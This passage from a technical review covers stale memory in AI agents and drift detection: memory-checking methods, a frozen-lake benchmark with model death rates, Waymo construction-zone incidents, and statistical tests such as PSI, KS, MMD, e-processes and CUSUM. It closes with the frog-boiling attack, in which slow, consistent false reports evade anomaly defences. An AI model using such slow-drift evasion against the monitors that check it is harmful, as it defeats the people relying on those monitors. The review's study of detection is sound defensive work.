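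The extra accuracy takes many more tokens. In the small trial, CUPMEM used about 2 million tokens per episode, TRACE 500,000, and simpler methods around 217,000. CUPMEM runs its checks on every new conversation, including those that change nothing.

A check also has to keep valid memories. In another of Xiong and colleagues' tests, an agent that returned with an empty memory avoided all the stale notes but lost the valid ones too. TRACE kept 93 to 98 per cent of the available valid information, depending on the model, and rejected at least 98 per cent of the invalid information.

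### Tracking what each memory came from

CUPMEM has to guess which old memories a change might affect. An agent that records where each memory came from could look them up. Suppose an agent learns that a hotel has rooms on 10 January, concludes that the hotel suits its user, and builds a travel plan on that conclusion. If the hotel then sells out, the conclusion and the plan are in doubt too, even if neither mentions room availability.

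Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store memories as a graph in which links record that one memory supports another or that a decision used it. A language model compares new evidence with the memories and identifies any that it directly replaces. The software then follows the links outward and gives each memory one of four states:

- *Superseded*: the evidence has directly replaced it, like the note that rooms are available.
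- *Needs verification*: it rests on a superseded memory, like the conclusion that the hotel is suitable.
- *Historical only*: it records a decision based on doubtful information, like the travel plan.
- *Active*: the change doesn't reach it. A note about a similar hotel stays active because no link connects it to the sold-out one.

The software keeps each memory's original text and uses the states to raise or lower the memory's rank when the agent searches for current information. Truth maintenance systems used the same principle in the 1970s, but they worked on formal statements, while PACMI needs a language model to judge whether one sentence replaces another.

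Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. It made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative, a system that links related notes without tracking whether they are still valid. Its whole advantage came from questions that presupposed an outdated fact. A simplified version of CUPMEM scored 80 per cent overall, but it lacked the original's search for indirectly affected memories. Another method, in which a language model rewrote old memories in place, identified every directly outdated memory but answered only 42 per cent of questions about the past correctly, because the rewriting had erased the earlier values.

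The links contributed less than the main result suggests. Before answering, PACMI also checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact and, if so, adds a correction to the prompt. Without this check, errors on questions that assumed a superseded fact rose from 3 to 50 out of 100. When PACMI didn't follow links, total errors rose only from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.057$). Each case had only six old memories, and the answering model usually saw five entries, including the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences without the links. Links may matter more in a memory of thousands of entries.

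The benchmark also supplied the links. A deployed agent would have to record them as it worked or reconstruct them from text, and every missing link would leave a memory looking active when it shouldn't.

### A map with holes in it

*When Memory Lies*, the paper behind the grid benchmark mentioned earlier, measured how much unchecked stale memory harms an agent that moves. In this test, SpatialSTALE, an agent crosses a frozen lake laid out as an eight-by-eight grid, with one remembered claim about each cell. Some claims are outdated because solid ice has melted into fatal holes or holes have frozen over. The agent always sees the whole current grid, either as a list of coordinates or as a picture.

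The researchers first asked models to identify the stale claims. They scored the answers by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged claims that really were stale and $R$ is the share of stale claims that the model flagged. With the grid as text, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5.1 all averaged above 0.88. With the same grid as a picture, Qwen3.6-Plus stayed at 0.887, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.13, GPT-4o lost 0.60 and GLM-5.1 fell to 0.067.

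GLM-5.1 seems to have answered from memory rather than from the picture. It flagged claims that a cell was safe 5.0 per cent of the time when the cell was still safe and 4.5 per cent of the time when the cell had become a hole. Its explanations never expressed doubt and often described cells that were not in the picture. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model has compared its memory with the picture.

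The researchers then had the models cross the lake with the grid given as text. In one condition the agent had no memory, and in another it had all 64 claims, unchecked. In a third, a filter first showed the model the current grid and the claims, ten at a time, and removed the claims the model judged stale. The table gives the percentage of crossings that ended in a hole when the changes came in clusters. Each figure is based on 250 crossings.

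| Model | No memory | Unchecked memory | Filtered memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 74.4 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0 | 49.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6 | 21.6 | 10.0 |

The figures are most extreme for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With unchecked memory, its fatal crossings averaged 8.5 steps, compared with 14.5 for successful ones, because it followed old claims straight into new holes. Unchecked memory did much less harm to Qwen3.6-Plus, but all four models died more often with it than with no memory.

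The check helped GPT-4o less when it reviewed all 64 claims in a single query instead of in batches. Its death rate was then 66.0 per cent, not much better than with no check.

When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's judgments about which claims were stale with the true answers, the success rate changed by no more than two percentage points. The filter was already finding nearly all the stale claims. The remaining deaths occurred because GPT-4o sometimes stepped into a hole that was visible in the current grid, even after the filter had removed the claim that the cell was safe. The researchers ran this comparison only on GPT-4o, so a model that navigates better might benefit more or less from having the true answers.

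Running without memory was the safest choice for every model in the table because the design lets the agent see the whole lake, so it has no use for notes about it. Memory is valuable for places the agent can't see, but the filter would have nothing to compare the notes with there.

### Stored maps and live sensors in cars

Self-driving cars have to make the same comparison. Many carry a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and crossings, and use it together with cameras and other sensors. Roadworks can make the map wrong overnight. Trust but Verify, a public dataset available since 2021, contains examples of real map changes.

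More recent work both detects changes and repairs the map. *SceneEdited* (2025) poses the problem of correcting an outdated three-dimensional city map from current photographs. A program can do this in one step, or first mark the changed places and then redraw only those. In *RTMap* (2025), the car builds a map as it drives, estimates how certain each element is, and combines evidence from repeated trips along the same road while looking for changes. But *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reliably detecting every local change as an open problem.

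Repeated trips are useful because real changes are rare and a parked van can hide a lane marking. Let $p$ be the probability that a stretch of road has changed, $d$ the chance that one pass flags a real change, and $f$ the chance that it flags an unchanged road. If the errors on different passes are independent, then after $k$ flags in a row

$$\frac{P(\text{changed})}{P(\text{unchanged})} = \frac{p}{1-p}\left(\frac{d}{f}\right)^k.$$

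Suppose one stretch of road in a thousand has changed, and each pass flags 95 per cent of changed stretches and 1 per cent of unchanged ones. The probability of a real change is 9 per cent after one flag and 90 per cent after two. The second figure assumes that errors on the two passes are independent, which would not hold if a van parked there all week caused a false flag both times.

A 9 per cent chance is too low to justify changing a whole fleet's map, but it is a good reason for the car that is there to slow down. The robotaxi company Waymo adopted a similar rule after its cars drove into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the updated software reduces speed when a car detects that it may be in such a zone.

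The same report says that six cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. Near San Francisco, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The signs and cones contradicted the assumption that the road was open, but the cars either failed to recognise them or gave them too little weight. The report does not attribute the failures to an outdated map.

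Similar incidents followed in the autumn, including three in November, days after another software update. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an official notice that cites "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. That wording again points to perception and driving decisions, and does not mention a stored map.

### An agent looks where its picture points

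Comparison works only if a contradicting observation arrives. STALE guarantees one in every scenario, and SpatialSTALE shows the agent the entire grid at every step. A deployed agent sees only what its feeds deliver, and chooses much of that itself. If a fraction $q$ of its observations bear on an outdated claim, and the check recognises the conflict with probability $d$ each time, the average wait is

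$$\frac{1}{q\,d}$$

observations. A check that catches every conflict but gets a relevant observation only once in a hundred takes 100 observations on average. One that catches half of them but gets a relevant observation one time in five takes 10. The benchmarks measure something close to $d$, while $q$ depends on where the agent looks.

This makes errors that keep the agent away from a place last much longer than errors that draw it there. If a purchasing agent wrongly believes that a supplier has paper in stock, it places an order and finds out when the order fails. If it wrongly believes that the supplier has run out, it buys elsewhere and may never learn that the paper is back in stock. Discovering an error by acting on it can cause serious harm, as on the frozen lake.

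Expectations also shape how an agent reads what it sees. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty, for example, took a radar echo for the buoy he expected. An observation can match the agent's picture because the feed is frozen, or contradict it because someone fabricated the observation.

An agent can raise $q$ by using some of its observations to check claims that its current plan gives it no reason to check. The purchasing agent could query one rejected supplier a week, chosen at random. With 20 rejected suppliers, it would take 20 weeks on average to check any particular one again, so it would do better to start with the suppliers that would save the most money if they were back in stock.

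## Statistical tests for a change in the input stream

Comparing memories with observations checks one claim at a time, whereas a drift test checks whether many recent inputs, taken together, come from the same distribution as a reference, the data treated as normal. The test can detect a change that doesn't contradict anything the agent has written down. But inputs can also change while the agent's picture is still right, and the test may miss a frozen feed because its inputs hardly change.

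### From a reference sample to an alarm

Most drift tests follow the same steps:

1. Collect a reference sample from a period when the feed was working properly.
2. Collect a window of recent inputs, such as the last 200 messages.
3. Calculate a distance between the two samples.
4. Compare the distance with a threshold that random variation alone would seldom exceed.
5. Raise an alarm if the distance is above the threshold.

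The tests differ mainly in the distance. The population stability index (PSI), long popular in credit scoring, sorts inputs into $r$ categories. If category $j$ has a share $p_j$ of the reference and $q_j$ of the recent window, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{r} (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.10 means little change and a value of 0.25 or more calls for action. Suppose an agent answers a shop's email, and the topics of its messages shift as follows:

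| Topic | Reference | Recent | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 × ln(1.25) = 0.022 |
| Billing | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Returns | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 × ln(0.667) = 0.041 |

The total is 0.063, or "little change". The rule of thumb ignores the number of messages, however. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends a threshold that takes it into account. With $n$ reference items, $m$ recent ones and no real change, the quantity

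$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\text{PSI}$$

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $r-1$ degrees of freedom. For three categories, it exceeds 5.99 only 5 per cent of the time. With 100 messages in each sample it comes to 50 × 0.063 = 3.1, which chance could easily produce. With 1,000 in each it comes to 31, which is strong evidence of a change.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test works on numbers and needs no categories. Let $F(x)$ be the share of values in a sample that are no larger than $x$. The distance is the widest gap between the two curves:

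$$D = \sup_x \big|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\big|.$$

If 40 per cent of the delivery prices in the reference but only 25 per cent of the recent ones are 5 euros or less, $D$ is at least 0.15. The test handles one numeric field at a time, so a record with 14 such fields needs 14 tests.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records, each treated as a vector. It uses a similarity function $k$, commonly $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

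$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{\text{within reference}} + \overline{k}_{\text{within recent}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{between}},$$

where each bar is an average over pairs. If the two samples come from the same source, records resemble each other as much across the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. To set the threshold, software usually shuffles the records between the samples many times and notes how large the distance gets by chance. MMD compares every pair, so doubling the samples quadruples the work. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, propose a cheaper alternative that counts how often the nearest neighbours of a reference item also belong to the reference.

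### Five detectors over a simulated month

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran these three tests and two others on census records with 14 fields. The two others were least-squares density difference (LSDD), which also compares whole records, and adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds. Each detector examined one batch a day for 30 days, and Singh repeated every run five times.

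In the first experiment, every batch came from the reference data, so any alarm was false. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with 100, on 12 with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. Ba's formula explains much of this. Singh sorted each field into ten categories, so with a large reference and no change, PSI averages roughly $9/m$ for a batch of $m$ records. For a batch of 50, the average is 0.18, just below the threshold, and each of the 14 fields could cross the threshold by chance. For a batch of 200, the average is 0.045.

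In the second experiment, Singh gradually raised the ages in the records over ten days, by a total of 5 to 20 years. The table shows the results for batches of 200. The last four columns give the percentage of days in the drift period with an alarm.

| Detector | False alarm days in 30 | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.2 | 30 | 68 | 86 | 90 |
| PSI | 1.6 | 40 | 66 | 74 | 84 |
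| LSDD | 0.2 | 8 | 48 | 64 | 74 |
| Adversarial validation | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 46 |
| MMD | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the KS test took 7.4 days to detect the smallest shift and 2.0 days to detect the largest. If the ages rose evenly, they were about three to four years too high when the alarm sounded. Slower drift took longer to detect but hardly changed this error, because Singh kept the reference fixed.

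MMD detected nothing here because only one field in 14 changed and the default similarity function was barely sensitive to it. MMD does better when many fields change together. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) re-ran an established image benchmark with 1,000 samples per test. When the mix of image classes changed in the handwritten-digit data, MMD detected the change in 60 per cent of cases, while two versions of the KS test detected it in at most 27 per cent.

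### Detectors that watch the error rate

Another family of detectors ignores the inputs and watches how often the system is wrong. DDM, the drift detection method, keeps a running error rate $p_i$ after $i$ answers, along with its standard error $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. It remembers the values at the point where their sum was lowest, and raises an alarm when

$$p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3\,s_{\min}.$$

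Suppose a system gets 10 per cent of its first 1,000 answers wrong, its best record so far, and its error rate then doubles. The drift detection method (DDM) typically raises the alarm after about 240 more answers. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a list of recent results and checks whether it can be split into an older and a newer part whose error rates differ by more than chance would explain. If so, it raises an alarm and discards the older part.

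These detectors respond to errors, which are what the operator cares about, but they need to be given a record of whether each answer was right, and an agent often never gets one. A customer who was given the wrong opening hours may shop elsewhere without reporting the mistake. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, mention card fraud that takes weeks to confirm, and lenders who learn the outcomes only of loans they approved. In the lending case, the system's own decisions determine which of its errors are discovered.

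The overall error rate also changes when the mix of cases changes. Prati and de Faria simulated a classifier that recognised 90 per cent of positive cases and 70 per cent of negative ones. When only the proportion of positives changed, DDM's false alarm rate rose by as much as 70 percentage points, although the classifier was as accurate as before on each kind of case.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared both families on artificial streams of 20,000 items. In two types of stream, the rule linking inputs to correct answers changed abruptly halfway through. In a third, only the inputs changed, and in a fourth, nothing did. Oda ran each type ten times. With the detectors at their default settings, the results were:

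| Detector | What it watches | False alarm rate | Missed changes | Delay (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | Errors | 18% | 60% of one rule change | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | Errors | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| EDDM, a variant of DDM | Errors | 100% | – | – |
| Page-Hinkley | Errors | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 | Inputs | 0% | All rule changes | 1,000 |
| Oda's method | Both | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

On the streams that never changed, DDM raised an alarm in 80 per cent of runs.

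The default settings allow very different numbers of false alarms, so Oda also adjusted each detector until it raised none on unchanged streams, then tested it on new streams. No setting of DDM or EDDM eliminated false alarms. Page-Hinkley and ADWIN each had a setting that did, but with those settings Page-Hinkley missed every instance of one of the rule changes and ADWIN missed 60 per cent of them.

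Oda's method tests separately for a change in the inputs and for a change in the rule. The test for a rule change needs correct answers. When these arrived 1,000 items late, its detection delay grew from 1,300 to 2,300 items, while the input test was unaffected. All the changes in the artificial streams were abrupt, so the results don't show how the detectors handle gradual changes.

A second model can supply some of the missing feedback. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a few human judgments with many from another model, which shortened the time to an alarm when a question-answering model began to fail. But the second model also makes errors. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge caught 55 per cent of agents' failures and wrongly flagged 5 per cent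 of healthy cases. A judge that reads the same stale feed as the agent would also tend to approve the agent's mistakes.

### The cost of testing again and again

A test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time it runs. If an operator runs it every week for a year and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 0.93.$$

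The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For 52 tests, each must run at about the 0.1 per cent level. In the shop example, this raises the threshold from 5.99 to 13.9, and detecting the same shift in topics takes about 440 messages in each sample instead of 190. For monitoring many fields at once, Ba uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict because it limits only the expected share of alarms that are false.

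Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it. Without a correction, testing 14 independent fields at the 5 per cent level should have produced an alarm on about half the days. The supposedly uncorrected KS test raised one on less than one day in 30, so the software may have applied a correction in both versions.

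An operator who intends to monitor an agent indefinitely can't divide the significance level by the number of tests, because that number has no limit. Consecutive windows also overlap, so their results aren't independent. Researchers often handle both problems by running the whole monitor on many simulated streams that don't change and choosing a threshold that few of those streams ever cross. When Prati and de Faria used a standard threshold for a single test, between 8 and 68 per cent of unchanged streams set off an alarm at some point. They then raised the threshold until the figure was 5 per cent.

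### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

An e-process avoids the problem by treating monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. It starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each new item arrives, the test chooses a feature to bet on and a stake $\lambda_t$, using only past data. If $r_t$ is the amount by which the feature exceeds its average in the reference, the wealth after $t$ items is

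$$W_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} (1 + \lambda_s r_s).$$

Suppose the shop's agent bets on messages about returns, which make up 20 per cent of the reference, with a stake of 0.5. Each such message multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and any other message multiplies it by 0.9. If nothing has changed, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. An operator can therefore check after every message, raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, and still have at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the agent's whole life. If returns rise to 30 per cent from the start, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 110 messages.

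A late change takes longer to detect, because the bettor slowly loses money while nothing is happening. After 500 unchanged messages, the wealth is typically around 0.0002, and the same rise in returns takes about 420 messages to detect. An e-detector therefore starts a fresh bet with every new item and adds up the wealth of all of them:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

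With the alarm threshold at $1/\alpha$, false alarms will now eventually occur, but the average run length to the first one is guaranteed to be at least $1/\alpha$ items.

Both guarantees require the true average of the feature under normal conditions, which a monitor can only estimate from a reference sample. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the guarantee for e-detectors holds in the limit as the reference sample grows, provided that items are independent. In the paper's experiments, 30 reference items were enough to keep false alarms under control. In simulations reported in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), an e-process had false alarm rates of at most 0.8 per cent with the known average and between 1.0 and 4.5 per cent with an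 average estimated from 500 items.

Valid tests also detect changes somewhat more slowly. Oda's e-process raised no false alarms but took 20 per cent longer to detect changes than repeated ordinary tests. Leong gave an e-process and a KS test the same reference data, and the KS test needed 27.5 items on average to detect a change, compared with 35.7 for the e-process.

### Real data in its natural order

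Real streams often lack the clear initial period without change that simulated streams have. Prati and de Faria trained classifiers on the early part of two datasets, Australian electricity prices and airline delays, and then froze the classifiers. They monitored accuracy separately on positive and negative cases, so that a change in the proportion of each would not affect the results. They first built test streams by drawing later records at random, and set the thresholds so that 5 per cent of unchanged streams would raise an alarm. When they kept the records in their natural order, 68 to 99 per cent of streams raised an alarm at the same thresholds.

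The false alarms arise partly because neighbouring records resemble each other. Electricity prices half an hour apart are usually similar, so a window of 200 records contains much less independent information than 200 random draws. When Prati and de Faria corrected for this by setting the thresholds on streams in natural order, the false alarm rate on the electricity data fell from 99 per cent to between 22 and 25 per cent. But the chance of detecting a deterioration they had introduced deliberately also fell, from over 90 per cent to between 9 and 29 per cent.

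The remaining alarms were false only in the sense that the detector had found real drift in the data instead of the change the researchers had introduced. An operator would also struggle to separate such drift from other changes, because a feed that is always changing slightly has no stable period from which to set a threshold.

Gradual drift caused fewer problems for the detector than natural order did. In simulated streams, the detector caught 86 per cent of sudden 20-percentage-point drops in accuracy on negative cases. The rate was only a few percentage points lower when the drop was gradual, but it was 70 per cent when the old conditions kept returning.

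### What changes for a language-model agent

Much of what an agent receives is text, which these tests cannot compare directly. Each text can first be turned into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that places similar texts close together, and MMD can then be applied to the embeddings. Leong did this with prompts to safety classifiers. When mostly harmful prompts replaced harmless ones, MMD detected the change in all 120 streams, in the first full window of 100 prompts. This change was far bigger than the one caused by a few outdated pages appearing among good ones. In a separate test, Leong mixed in the new prompts gradually, and the KS test took 94 prompts to detect the change when the transition lasted 50 prompts, and 210 when it lasted 200.

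Another solution is to have a model assign labels. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that labels users' queries along 21 dimensions, such as intent and tone, and compares the share of queries with each label to the share in a test set. The system serves an agentic product with hundreds of millions of users. It tracks what people ask rather than what the retrieved documents contain. Labels also make an alarm easier to interpret. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to generate yes-or-no questions to bet on, and monitored AI-drafted clinical notes with them around a known software update. Betting on embeddings detected the update faster, but the hospital's staff found the questions more useful because they showed what had changed.

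A single agent has far fewer inputs than a product like Microsoft's. An agent that makes 20 searches a day needs ten days to fill one of Singh's batches of 200, and by then it may have acted on stale information many times. Pooling inputs from many agents shortens the wait, but only for changes that affect them all.

A harmless change in tasks can also cause false alarms. In Leong's experiments, the KS test's false alarm rate was 4.3 per cent on prompts like those used to set its threshold, but 23.4 per cent on a harmless mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations. Setting the threshold on such a mixture reduced the rate to 2.6 per cent. Dubey found that a monitor calibrated on agents running Qwen2.5 7B raised false alarms in 75 per cent of healthy runs when the agents ran Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks and tools.

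The agent's own queries also shape the stream. When a travel agent finishes a trip to Norway and starts on one to Peru, its search results change completely, although nothing has gone wrong with the search tool. Oda's distinction between a change in inputs and a change in the rule could be applied here by treating the query as the input and the result as the answer. The agent sees both, so nobody has to supply a correct answer. A change in the queries alone comes from the agent's own work, but different results for similar queries suggest that the feed or the world has changed. Oda did not test the method on agents.

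*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) repeated 2,000 web searches for each of two sets of questions after three months. The overlap between the old and new top three pages averaged 0.47 on one set and 0.40 on the other, where 1 means identical. A system that used the pages to check answers still stayed within its permitted error rate, even with thresholds set on the old results. A drift test on the page addresses would therefore have raised an alarm over a change that did no harm. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), however, linked changes in users' prompts over time to lower performance in a study of 192 real settings.

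Few studies from 2025 or 2026 test such monitors on the inputs of working agents. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a legal agent whose document index is refreshed with outdated case law. It recommends an alert when, for example, 80 per cent of the retrieved text comes from new or unverified sources, but reports no measurements. Dubey did test monitors, using 2,823 recorded runs, mostly by small open models. The main monitor was trained on healthy runs and tracked the text of each step, the model's confidence and its use of tools. It caught 48 to 100 per cent of cases in which an agent got stuck in a loop, depending on the dataset. It caught 0 to 20 per cent of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document, which more closely resembles a stale feed.

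## Why slow change is hard to catch

A drift test on windows of recent inputs evaluates each window separately. If the stockroom agent's count is off by one more item each day, no single window looks unusual, and the test discards the slight deviation it found before moving on to the next. To catch gradual divergence, a test has to add up these deviations across windows. It also has to measure them from a stable reference, not one that follows the recent data.

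### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far readings exceed their normal average. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the upward half of the test as

$$S_i = \max\big(0,\ S_{i-1} + x_i - \mu_0 - k\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the latest reading, $\mu_0$ the normal average and $k$ an allowance subtracted each time. A second total does the same for readings below the average. While nothing is wrong, the allowance keeps pulling the total back to zero. After a lasting rise the total climbs, and the test raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. Common choices are half a standard deviation for the allowance and four for the threshold.

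Suppose four readings lie 0.9, 0.2, 1.1 and 0.8 standard deviations above the average. If we subtract 0.5 from each reading and keep a running total, the total goes to 0.4, 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0. None of these readings is remarkable, but if the pattern continues, the total reaches 4 after about 16 readings.

If the size of the change is known in advance, a better version adds up log-likelihood ratios. Each one measures how much more probable a reading is after the change than before it. For readings with a standard deviation of 1 whose average rises by $\delta$, the total becomes

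$$S_i = \max\big(0,\ S_{i-1} + \delta\,(x_i - \delta/2)\big),$$

which is the earlier formula with an allowance of $\delta/2$, multiplied by $\delta$. This version has a simple rule for the threshold $h$. As Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove, setting $h$ to the natural logarithm of the wanted time between false alarms guarantees at least that time on average. For 10,000 readings, $h = 9.21$, and for a million it is only 13.8.

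After the change, each reading adds $\delta^2/2$ on average, so the alarm takes about $2h/\delta^2$ readings. With $h = 9.21$, that is about 18 readings for a jump of one standard deviation and 1,840 for a jump of a tenth of a standard deviation. For an abrupt change between two known distributions, no test with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay.

### A ramp measured against two references

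In gradual divergence the average keeps moving, say by $c$ standard deviations per reading. After $n$ readings it has moved by $cn$, and the latest reading adds $(cn)^2/2$ to the total on average. With a fixed reference and a test matched to the ramp, the evidence after $n$ readings is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(ci)^2}{2} \approx \frac{c^2n^3}{6}.$$

The alarm sounds when this reaches $h$, which gives

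$$\text{delay} \approx \left(\frac{6h}{c^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{error at alarm} \approx (6hc)^{1/3}.$$

Now suppose the reference moves. The test compares each reading with what was normal $m$ readings ago, which is roughly what happens when the reference is the average of the last $2m$ readings. The reference follows the drift at a constant distance of $cm$, so each reading adds only $(cm)^2/2$, however far the average has travelled. Then

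$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{2h}{(cm)^2}, \qquad \text{error at alarm} \approx \frac{2h}{cm^2}.$$

The table gives both results for $h = 9.21$ and $m = 50$, with errors in standard deviations.

| Drift per reading | Fixed: delay | Fixed: error | Moving: delay | Moving: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 240 | 0.48 | 1,840 | 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 381 | 0.38 | 7,370 | 7.4 |
| 0.0005 | 605 | 0.30 | 29,500 | 14.7 |

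Slower drift takes longer to detect against a fixed reference, but it has done less harm by the time the alarm sounds. If the reference moves, however, halving the speed of the drift doubles the error.

These figures are approximations. They replace each reading's random contribution with its average, treat the readings as independent and the reference as free of noise, and assume a test tuned to the exact speed of the drift. The threshold rule is also cautious: it guarantees at least 10,000 readings between false alarms, but for a gap as small as 0.05 the actual interval would be millions of readings. If an operator lowered the threshold until false alarms came every 10,000 readings, a standard approximation for CUSUM suggests that the moving reference in the middle row would give an alarm after about 1,500 readings, at an error of 1.5 standard deviations. That is still four times the error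 with the fixed reference, whose threshold could also be lowered.

Lowering the threshold does not make the test useful if the drift is slow enough. At a tenth of the drift speed in the middle row, the same calculation gives an alarm after about 7,400 readings, compared with 10,000 with no drift. When an alarm takes as long as the usual time between false alarms, the operator cannot tell whether drift caused it, because a false alarm would probably have occurred by then anyway.

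The test does worse when its allowance is too large for the drift. With the common allowance of half a standard deviation and a drift of 0.001 standard deviations per reading, the total has no tendency to rise for the first 500 readings, even against a fixed reference. Against the moving reference, the gap never exceeds 0.05 standard deviations, which is well below the allowance, so the total never has a tendency to rise.

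### What the theory and the measurements support

The fixed-reference formula follows from a general result in Liang and colleagues' paper. As false alarms become rarer, no test can have a shorter average delay than the time the expected evidence takes to reach $h$. A version of CUSUM that searches recent readings for the drift's most likely starting point achieves this limit if it searches back further than the expected delay, which is 381 readings in the middle row. It still achieves the limit when the drift's speed is unknown, if it tries a range of speeds and uses the one that fits best.

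Lowering the false-alarm rate delays detection less for a steadily growing change than for an abrupt one that then stays constant. Cutting false alarms from one per thousand readings to one per million doubles the minimum delay for an abrupt change but adds only 26 per cent for a steady ramp, because later readings in a ramp provide much more evidence.

A change can also fade. Liang and colleagues show that their guarantee fails if the evidence per reading shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, since the total then grows only logarithmically. With a moving reference, even a lasting jump stops producing evidence altogether once the reference catches up, after $m$ readings. With $m = 50$ and an alarm threshold of $h = 9.21$, the reference usually absorbs a jump of less than about 0.6 standard deviations before the alarm can sound.

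Measurements also show that slow changes take longer to detect. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) tested a detector on simulated changes in radio interference. The detector found an abrupt step within a few hundred samples, but took about ten times as long to find a gradual ramp or a shift in network load alone. It missed the load shift altogether in about a quarter of runs. In *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026), a monitored rate rose from 10 to 40 over 50 observations, and the alarm came after 23 observations on average, when the rate had already more than doubled.

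### The frog-boiling studies

The drift described so far is accidental, but someone who causes drift deliberately can choose its speed to evade the detector. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2009), Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues tested this on network coordinate systems, which file-sharing programs use to find nearby computers. Each computer gives itself a position on an imaginary map, where the distance between two positions predicts how long a message takes to travel between the two computers. It corrects its position from time to time using the positions other computers report. The attack is named after the popular story that a frog will not notice water heating slowly.

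An earlier defence rejected any report that differed too much from recently accepted ones, which worked against computers that reported random positions. Chan-Tin and colleagues had some computers falsify their reports slightly and consistently, on a worldwide research network of about 400 computers. When 5 per cent of the computers did this, the median error in predicted travel time reached 28 per cent after two hours and 57 per cent after 14, compared with 11 per cent without an attack. Random false reports from 11 per cent of the computers had produced an error of only about 23 per cent, even with no defence.

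In 2011, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues published an extended version under the same title, which added two stronger defences:

- A Kalman filter predicts how large a computer's error should be and rejects a report if the measured error is too different. The researchers made 8 per cent of the machines trustworthy, and these set the filter's parameters. Even with 20 per cent of the machines lying, the filter flagged very few false reports. The median error did not change either, but the map was splitting into two groups. The average distance to the other group's centre rose to 2.2 times the distance to a machine's own.
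- The Veracity system asks seven witnesses to check each reported position and accepts it if at least four find the error tolerable. With 15 per cent of the machines lying, the same ratio rose to 3, and no check ever failed.

The original defence stopped only very large lies. Voting probably didn't help because every witness applied the same tolerance to one small step at a time, and the witnesses' own positions were also moving.

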